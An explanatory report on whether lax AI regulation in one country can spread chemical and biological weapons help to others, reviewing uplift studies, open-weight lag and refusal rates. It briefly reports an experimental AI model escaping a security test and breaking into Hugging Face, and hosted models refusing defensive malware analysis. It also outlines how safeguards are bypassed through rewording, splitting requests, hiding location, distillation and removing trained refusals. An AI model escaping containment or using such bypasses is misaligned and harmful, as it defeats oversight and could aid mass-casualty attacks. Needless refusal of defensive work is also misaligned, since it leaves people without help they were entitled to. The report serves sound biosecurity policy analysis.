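# Cross-border misuse of generative AI: can weak regulation in one country spread help with chemical and biological weapons to others?

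## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

The more capable generative AI models can explain a laboratory procedure or help find out why an experiment failed. Students and scientists use that help every day, but it could also serve someone who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon. A government can require developers in its territory to prevent such use. Suppose country A does so and country B does not. If a developer in B publishes a model with weak protections, a person in A can download it and get the help even though every developer in A has obeyed the law.

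The market already looks somewhat like this. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, September 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep their most powerful models to themselves, while Chinese developers give theirs away. Seven of the ten models most used in August on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and free to download. OpenRouter sells access to models running on other companies' machines, so this figure measures popularity, not downloads. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no common standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model. A company can therefore freely release a model that another company has judged too dangerous to release.

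People draw opposite conclusions from this. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere, and asked what the alternative was to letting capable models spread. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends working towards global guardrails, but advises scepticism about how well they will work and focuses mainly on detecting and withstanding attacks. Whether the scenario is as dangerous as it sounds is a separate question, which depends on several largely unrelated facts.

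### Uplift

The relevant kind of help is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve towards a weapon with an AI model than with the resources they already have. A model that repeats the contents of a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The same model may help one person a great deal and another not at all. The Belfer Center counts as uplift both a novice becoming competent and a trained researcher gaining a new technique.

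Any such comparison needs a baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, describes uplift studies as comparing people who have a model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses open documents, search engines and ordinary software as the baseline. The choice gets harder as models spread. If the baseline includes last year's free models, each new release seems to add very little, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can build up into a large one.

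Someone might also answer far more questions correctly with a model's help and still fail to make anything. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates gains in knowledge from what it calls real uplift, a gain in what an unskilled person can do in the laboratory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

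Someone has to decide how much uplift is too much, and developers have mostly left it to judgement. Many set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer for setting its threshold at "material uplift" for a non-expert without defining how much was material. Anthropic has two thresholds, according to the Belfer Center. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to be above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but said the judgement about the higher one was much less clear than for earlier models.

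### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's answers. Anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it. People often call such models open source, although the developers seldom publish the training data or code as well. The same model can be available both ways, as a company's filtered online service and as weights on a public website without those filters.

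Downloading a model's weights transfers only some of its safeguards. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, and the effects of both measures are built into the weights. Other safeguards are separate programs and procedures run by the provider, and these are not included in the download.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
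|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Works as the developer intended | Still there, but the user can train the model on new material |
| Trained refusals | Work most of the time; some users get round them | Present at first; the user can train them away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs and updates them | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Monitoring of use | The provider can spot misuse and close the account | Nobody but the user sees the requests |
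| Account checks | The provider can ask who and where the customer is | None |

The safeguards in the left-hand column can fail. People get past those on hosted models by using false identities, rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Leaving out training data is also imperfect, because a model can often infer what is missing from related material, as the Belfer Center points out. But a provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Websites that distribute models can take one down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to casual users but does little to stop determined people, who can find another copy. Licence terms are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's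 models were used in Chinese military work that their licence forbade.

Developers of specialised tools for designing proteins or genetic sequences, many of them academics, usually publish these tools openly. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

Open models are also useful, which is partly why a country in B's position might decline to restrict them. In 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall recounts that Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

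### Chemical and biological weapons

Officials and developers tend to group chemical and biological weapons together, as Anthropic's thresholds do, but the worry applies to them unequally. A contagious pathogen copies itself as it spreads from person to person. COVID-19, whatever its origin, shows how much harm this can do. It caused at least 7 million reported deaths and, by an International Monetary Fund estimate that the Belfer Center quotes, about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. A chemical weapon does not spread from one victim to the next, so the harm depends on how much someone makes and how effectively they disperse it. Not every biological agent is contagious. Toxins, which living things produce but which do not reproduce, fall between the two categories and come under both of the treaties below.

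Chemical and biological weapons also differ in the materials they require. A chemical weapon takes large quantities of chemicals, and governments license and track trade in many of the important ones. Biological work can begin with very little material, and much of the equipment is common. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* contrasts it on this point with nuclear and radiological weapons. The treaty on biological weapons is the weaker of the two, although the danger is greater. Inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC), while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) has no inspectorate.

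Chemical and biological weapons also differ in what can cross borders. In the chemical case, the help crosses from B to A, and the attack happens where the attacker is. In the biological case, the harm can cross too. Someone in a third country could use B's model to cause an outbreak that reaches A, even if A had kept the model out and enforced its own law perfectly. There is less evidence on the chemical side because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, evaluators have given it less attention, and findings about biology do not simply carry over.

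### Who would use the help

What a model adds depends on who is using it. A lone novice lacks training, equipment and colleagues. An organised group may have money, premises and a few members with a scientific education. A state programme has expert staff, purpose-built laboratories and unpublished research, and the Belfer Center concludes that it is not held back by a lack of access to information. AI matters to a state mainly if specialised design tools can improve on what its experts can already do.

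The same report gives a historical reason for much of the concern. States able to build biological weapons have largely chosen not to use them, for fear of disgrace or of the disease spreading back to their own people, while some of those with fewer inhibitions have lacked the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, carried out a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its repeated attempts at biological weapons failed. The Belfer Center attributes this to gaps in knowledge that present AI systems could plausibly have filled. This is a conjecture about one group, but it is the clearest available illustration of what harmful uplift would look like.

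Researchers have not settled whether novices would gain the most from AI help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also expects the largest near-term gains among groups with some scientific background.

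The type of attacker also determines what a safeguard can do. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), an account of a report by the research institute RAND, describes six profiles of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual to a state nearly on a par with the United States. Cutting off information and materials may block the individual, but a state mostly has to be deterred. A foreign weapons programme could train or alter its own model whatever A's law required, so that law should be judged by how well it works against individuals and groups.

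### Three ways across a border

Download is the route in the opening scenario. Once the copy is made, it no longer depends on anyone in B.

Remote access lets people use a model in another country without moving it. A person in country A can use a lightly guarded service that runs in country B. Someone in a country that a careful provider does not serve can also try to use that provider's model by pretending to be somewhere else. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases show that people try this and that a provider can sometimes catch them, but not how many it missed.

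Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without moving its weights. A developer in country B asks a guarded model in country A many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model doesn't acquire the original's filters and account checks, which remain on the computers in A. If the developer then publishes the new model, anyone can download it, including people in A.

Thieves could also copy the weights of a hosted model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed public case of this was known as of December 2025. Theft is a failure of security more than of regulation, but the result would resemble an open release of a model its developer had meant to keep private.

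### The four claims

Put together, the worry is a chain:

1. Some AI models give real uplift towards a chemical or biological weapon.
2. A version of such a model without working safeguards is available from at least one country.
3. Another country's law cannot keep that version out.
4. The barriers that remain do not make up for this.

All four conditions must hold for the same person, weapon and model. Evidence that a hosted model helps trained biologists cannot be combined with evidence that a novice can download a weaker model without safeguards to show that the worry holds.

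The claim of uplift would fail if people with a strong, unguarded model got no further than people with only the internet, both on paper and in practical work. Researchers cannot run the decisive experiment, which would mean trying to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. According to Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on worst cases, not demonstrated use, and expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Steph Guerra, the lead author of the RAND report, told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding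 against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This appears to conflict with Anthropic's judgement about its own models two months earlier, but RAND considered only events around ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, a far higher bar than Anthropic's lower threshold.

To refute the claim of availability, one would have to show that every downloadable model falls short of the level at which uplift begins, or that the safeguards inside the weights survive a determined effort to remove them. One sufficiently capable model with removable safeguards, released from one country, is enough to make the claim true. A refutation might also not hold for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best hosted models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so open-weight models may soon be able to do what only safeguarded hosted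 models can do now.

The legal claim is the easiest to overstate. It would be false if A could block the download, catch and punish enough users to deter the rest, or get B's developer to add lasting safeguards. It would be partly false if A's law stopped casual users but not determined ones. That would be a considerable gain against a non-contagious weapon, but with a contagious one A would also have to consider determined people everywhere else.

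The last claim concerns materials, laboratory skill, the checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers, and the police. It can be true even though these barriers exist. The number of successful attacks is roughly the number of people who try with adequate knowledge, multiplied by the share who get past the other barriers. If models made the number who try ten times larger, that share would have to fall to a tenth of what it was for the risk to stay level. But if the share is practically zero, even a tenfold rise in attempts changes little. The Belfer Center regards hands-on skill as the critical remaining barrier for a lone attacker and expects automated and contract laboratories to lower it. The claim could therefore be false today and become true without any change in the models.

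## How much do language models help with making a chemical or biological weapon?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have tried three ways to measure how much a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They give the model an exam, compare people who solve problems at a desk with and without a model, or make the same comparison in a laboratory. Exams are quick and cheap, so there are many results. A laboratory trial takes months, and researchers have published only one large trial. So far, tests that more closely resemble the real work of making a weapon have measured less help from models.

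### Exams for models

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical work with viruses, including why an experiment might have failed, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties. The experts scored 22.1% on average. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% in June 2026, according to Anthropic's system card, a document developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety.

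The experts averaged only 22.1% partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the answer has to pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Getting 56% of such questions right would require judging each statement correctly about 89% of the time. The model's lead is therefore real, but the scores exaggerate it. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues.

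Newer exams give similar results. On a test about human pathogens, all the models in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' reference score, although each expert had answered only some of the questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models software tools and tests them on tasks that require both biology and programming. The leading models match or exceed human experts on these tasks.

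These results leave little doubt that a model can have expert knowledge of laboratory problems, but they do not show that a user would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or succeed in following a correct one. The virology exam has also become less useful as a warning, because Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average, and its recent models score more than twice that.

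### Comparisons on paper

Early comparisons found little benefit from using language models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates the human studies since 2023. The first it lists is a classroom exercise in which chatbots supplied relevant information, but there was no comparison group working without one. In 2024 RAND had 15 small groups play the part of attackers, some using only the web and others also using a model, and found no significant difference between their plans. Anthropic also found no significant difference in a trial with 30 experts that year. The models tested are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

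By 2025 the evidence had changed. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for testing one model at a time, sometimes with only eight to ten participants.

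A study run by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between having several models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single computing task with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

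The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On such tasks, a participant could hardly do better than copy the model's answer, so the study is partly another test of the models. But it shows that a person without training can get expert-level answers from them. The safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

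The study could have exaggerated the gain because participants knew which group they were in, and a few had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would lack. In one long virology task, the researchers probably reduced the gain by giving participants the key scientific paper at the start, so those without models didn't have to find it. These features are unlikely to account for the whole fourfold difference. It is harder to judge how much correct written answers help someone who then has to do the practical work.

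### Beginners in a laboratory

Anthropic ran a controlled laboratory trial with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence that AI helped. In a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, the results favoured the five with AI over the five without, but the sample was far too small to be conclusive.

The large trial took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, took part in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used a harmless research virus. After safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, they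 got no guidance. They had to find out how to do each task and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

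The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other measures favoured the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the rate without AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest gain, but no gain is also possible, and a success rate more than about 2.6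 times as high looks unlikely. The researchers devised this analysis after they had seen how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

The main result does not rule out that models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

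The trial was in some ways easier than real life. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, the tasks were separate, and the researchers had simplified some of them. In other ways it was harder, because participants could not study at home, ask another person, or continue past eight weeks, limits that a determined attacker would not face. The trial is also better evidence about the chance of success than about how many people would try. Participants earned an hourly wage for turning up, but those with models still started more of the tasks.

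### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A trained biologist can tell when cells look unhealthy or handle a sample without contaminating it, but may not be able to explain how. Sceptics argue that nobody can learn this from a screen, so a novice would be unable to do the laboratory work even with help from a model that had perfect factual knowledge.

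At first sight, the two large studies of 2026 suggest that language models help more with written tasks than with laboratory work. The gain was about fourfold on written tasks but small and uncertain in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also distinguishes between digital analysis and physical work in this way. Both groups in the Active Site study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey technique better than text. Participants with models also became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping.

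The results of the individual tasks fit the objection less well. Models showed the clearest benefit in cell culture, where they should have helped least because the work depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. More than half of the people with only the internet also succeeded at it, far more than the researchers had expected. Apparently people can learn a good deal of this supposedly tacit skill from videos and by trial and error.

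Participants did much worse at assembling DNA. They had to work out which DNA fragments and reagents to use, and the models frequently got these wrong. A better model could correct this failure of knowledge and analysis without improving anyone's manual skills. The low success rate in producing the virus is harder to interpret, because participants could attempt that task only after they had succeeded with the cells.

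Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown what was going wrong. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped. We cannot tell from the trial how much of the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory came from poor manual skills, bad answers or bad questions. Only poor manual skills would remain a barrier with better models and users more practised at working with them.

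Machines may also do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had found changes that made a standard DNA procedure 79 times more efficient. Neither result involved a novice working alone, and someone still has to get access to the robot and supply it. But in both cases a model contributed to physical work, which the strongest version of the objection rules out.

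My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it treated tacit knowledge as a myth.

Very few people in either group finished the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and free materials. Lack of practical skill was still a serious barrier for beginners in 2025, but the results are weaker evidence that the barrier will stay as high.

### People with some training

A person who already has laboratory skills needs less from a model. People with basic university training may still gain more than novices, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts may use AI to cross into neighbouring fields. Active Site's data only weakly test whether experience affects how much models help. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to the help participants got with cell culture, but 84% of them scored 10 or less out of 30 for experience, so there were few better-trained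 people to compare.

Recent evidence on how much models help trained people comes mainly from Anthropic's exercises on paper. In June 2026, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a biologist beat all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the plant disease specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

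Every team had the model, so these exercises do not strictly measure uplift, and the time saved is an estimate. But they do suggest that a capable biologist can use a model to make up for lacking the relevant specialty. For an organised group that has a few scientists but lacks a particular specialist, this could matter more than anything a model can teach a beginner.

Results were less impressive in exercises closer to weapons work. Anthropic had five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, plan a catastrophic biological attack with Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing the material. Every plan had critical gaps, and reviewers found the model too optimistic and sometimes badly wrong. In the September tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught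 more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An untrained user would therefore get less help and miss more mistakes.

Results from November support the same conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's findings from further 16-hour exercises, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. In that exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Claude Mythos 5.2. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

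### Chemistry

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Most of the human studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* concern biology, as do all the laboratory trials described above. None of these studies is a chemical equivalent of Active Site's trial.

The most informative chemical study is again Anthropic's, from June 2026. Ten chemists with doctorates each worked alone on a plan involving a novel chemical agent, seven with Claude Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. Outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group and rated the overall uplift as moderate. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result considerably. The participants were all trained chemists, though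 not weapons specialists, so the study doesn't measure how much a novice would gain.

Anthropic also asked specialists in chemical defence to test the model. They rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the typical rating in biology. But the model made arithmetic errors, presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, and gave instructions for larger-scale production that only trained chemists could carry out. The plans looked plausible but were limited by untested physics and problems of scale. Difficulty in scaling up limits a chemical weapon more than a contagious pathogen.

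Expert opinion is not a very consistent measure either. In September, two chemistry experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third rated it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Such data are a weak basis for judging whether models help more with chemistry or biology.

### What developers have declared

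OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied the stricter safeguards tied to a capability threshold without claiming to have proved that a model had crossed it.

| Date | Model | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, while lacking "definitive evidence" of meaningful help |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether it passes the lower threshold, and treats it as passing; below the higher one |
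| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic again assumes the lower threshold, "conservatively"; below the higher one |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the higher threshold, according to Mowshowitz |

The companies made these decisions as a precaution, because they cannot rule out that their models would seriously help people with basic training. That is weaker than showing that such people could succeed. A company may have reasons to seem careful, and also reasons not to declare that a model has reached a threshold that would restrict its product, so these declarations cannot replace outside trials.

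Judgements about novel weapons have shifted faster. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to produce novel weapons. Four months later, it thought that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams at such work and "materially increase their chances of success". It still placed the model below the higher threshold, because that threshold requires a model to replace scarce, world-leading expertise, not just help experts work faster.

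Anthropic responded by offering the same model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as open to everyone, with strong biology safeguards, and Mythos as available by application to organisations doing beneficial research. Mowshowitz agrees that the newest model falls short of the higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have met it. He also doubts that exercises of this kind would give warning before a model crossed the threshold.

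## How close are freely downloadable models, and do their safeguards last?

On 3 December 2026, the most capable downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On a general index of ability, it matched the best hosted model of three months earlier. If biology and chemistry follow the same pattern, filters and account checks on hosted models only delay a determined person until a downloadable model can do the same things. Published weights could still be reasonably safe if developers built in a safeguard that users could not remove. Users can remove trained refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data comes closer to a lasting safeguard, but so far researchers have shown this only in small models.

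### Measuring the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days before a model's weights became public a publicly available hosted model had first reached the same score. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, that keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best hosted model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

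Averages over a longer period are somewhat higher. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

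The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. Its method borrows from item response theory, a kind of statistics that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. CAISI gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. On its scale, a model's odds of solving a task are roughly

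odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

so a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds. The lag is the time since the leading American models had the ability that the newer model has now. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

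The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* finds a much longer lag on eight benchmarks with private questions than on nine with public ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. CAISI also uses some unpublished tests.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
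| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), on release | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 1 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States), on release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | The best available | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | The best available, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months |
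| *How far behind are open models?* | The best available, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The best available, private tests | 8–10 months |

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). But if every Chinese developer had kept its weights private this year, the best downloadable model would have been an American one, Amazon's Ergo, which was published in December and trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by only about three months. The United States could therefore be either the careful country A or the lax country B in the scenario.

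### How much time do safeguards on hosted models buy?

If a hosted model crosses a capability threshold and its provider adds filters and monitoring, those safeguards delay an attacker who cannot get past them roughly until a developer elsewhere publishes weights with the same ability. Based on measurements of general capability, that delay is about four months, with a range of two to ten.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic placed above its lower threshold, became publicly available around 9 June 2026. Based on Raschka's figures, it scored at least 323 but less than 337. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it by 4 November with a score of 337, so Claude Fable 5's lead in general ability lasted less than five months.

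Anthropic and OpenAI put some models under stricter safeguards in mid-2025. Even with a ten-month lag, downloadable models would have matched the general ability of those models by about the middle of 2026. The safeguards were precautionary, so this does not show that dangerous models are now free to download, but the extra time those first safeguards provided has probably run out.

L also depends on where a threshold falls between two releases. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind hosted models when its weights came out at the end of July, so hosted models had reached its level in late April. If a threshold lay just above that level, hosted models could have crossed it in late April and Kimi K3.1 Pro only in November, more than six months later, assuming no other open-weight model crossed it in between. A lag measured on the day of a release is therefore close to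 the shortest possible delay in crossing a threshold.

Governments may get more warning than L suggests because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that told a government about such a model would give it extra time to prepare. A model's size can also make misuse harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Someone acting alone would have to rent powerful machines or use a company that hosts the model, and either supplier could in principle watch for misuse. This would be less of a problem for an organised group with money.

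It is uncertain whether the gap between open-weight and hosted models is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for hosted models. Hosted models can now handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, and if both rates continued, that lead would disappear in about eleven months. But METR reported in November 2026 that the leading models' task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months, so progress in hosted models has probably sped up since Mozilla's estimate.

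### Why the lag in biology could be different

General indexes combine many kinds of work, so a model can be close to the leaders overall but trail badly in one field, as Kimi K3 does in hacking. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it in July, with the safeguards of the American models switched off (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

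The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, could explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get few about hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI also filter biology requests, which could hold back copied models in biology too, although nobody has shown that it does.

Such a gap can also close quickly. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of hacking ability, up from 33% for Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

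Hosted models may be advancing more slowly in biology than in general. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability from earlier models but no distinct jump, although the model was OpenAI's new flagship. Open-weight developers catch up faster in a field where the leaders have slowed. L is close to zero for the specialised biological design tools that developers publish from the start.

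Direct tests of the leading open-weight models on biology and chemistry would be better evidence than guesses based on general scores, but governments have published few. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included expert-level science questions, some in biology and chemistry, but these measure ordinary scientific reasoning. Neither evaluation shows how much the model it tested would help someone make a weapon, and no outside group appears to have published an uplift study of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

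### What open-weight models refuse

The evidence is better on whether these models will help. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 requests written by specialists with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of these requests when they come from the general public, because they concern potentially catastrophic topics or research with serious potential for misuse. The other 144 are harmless, though some are borderline. Each model received every request ten times, and a panel of three other models judged whether each response gave the requested help.

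The open-weight models refused between 5.6% and 47.1% of the hazardous requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B refused the most, followed by its smaller version at 37.1% and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 at 33.4%. Two earlier Kimi models refused less than 30%. Among hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, but some older ones from OpenAI and Google refused fewer than one in five. Hosting a model allows the provider to add strong safeguards but does not guarantee that it will.

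These are refusals of plain requests that made no attempt to get round the safeguards. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or useful, so a low score shows that a model is permissive but not that it gives uplift. An old model, for example, might answer every request but get many of the answers wrong.

The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous requests, and using six models together raised this only to 388. While one permissive model is available, stricter refusals by most other developers make almost no difference to someone who just wants an answer. They matter more if the permissive model is also less capable, so their effect depends on the size of the lag.

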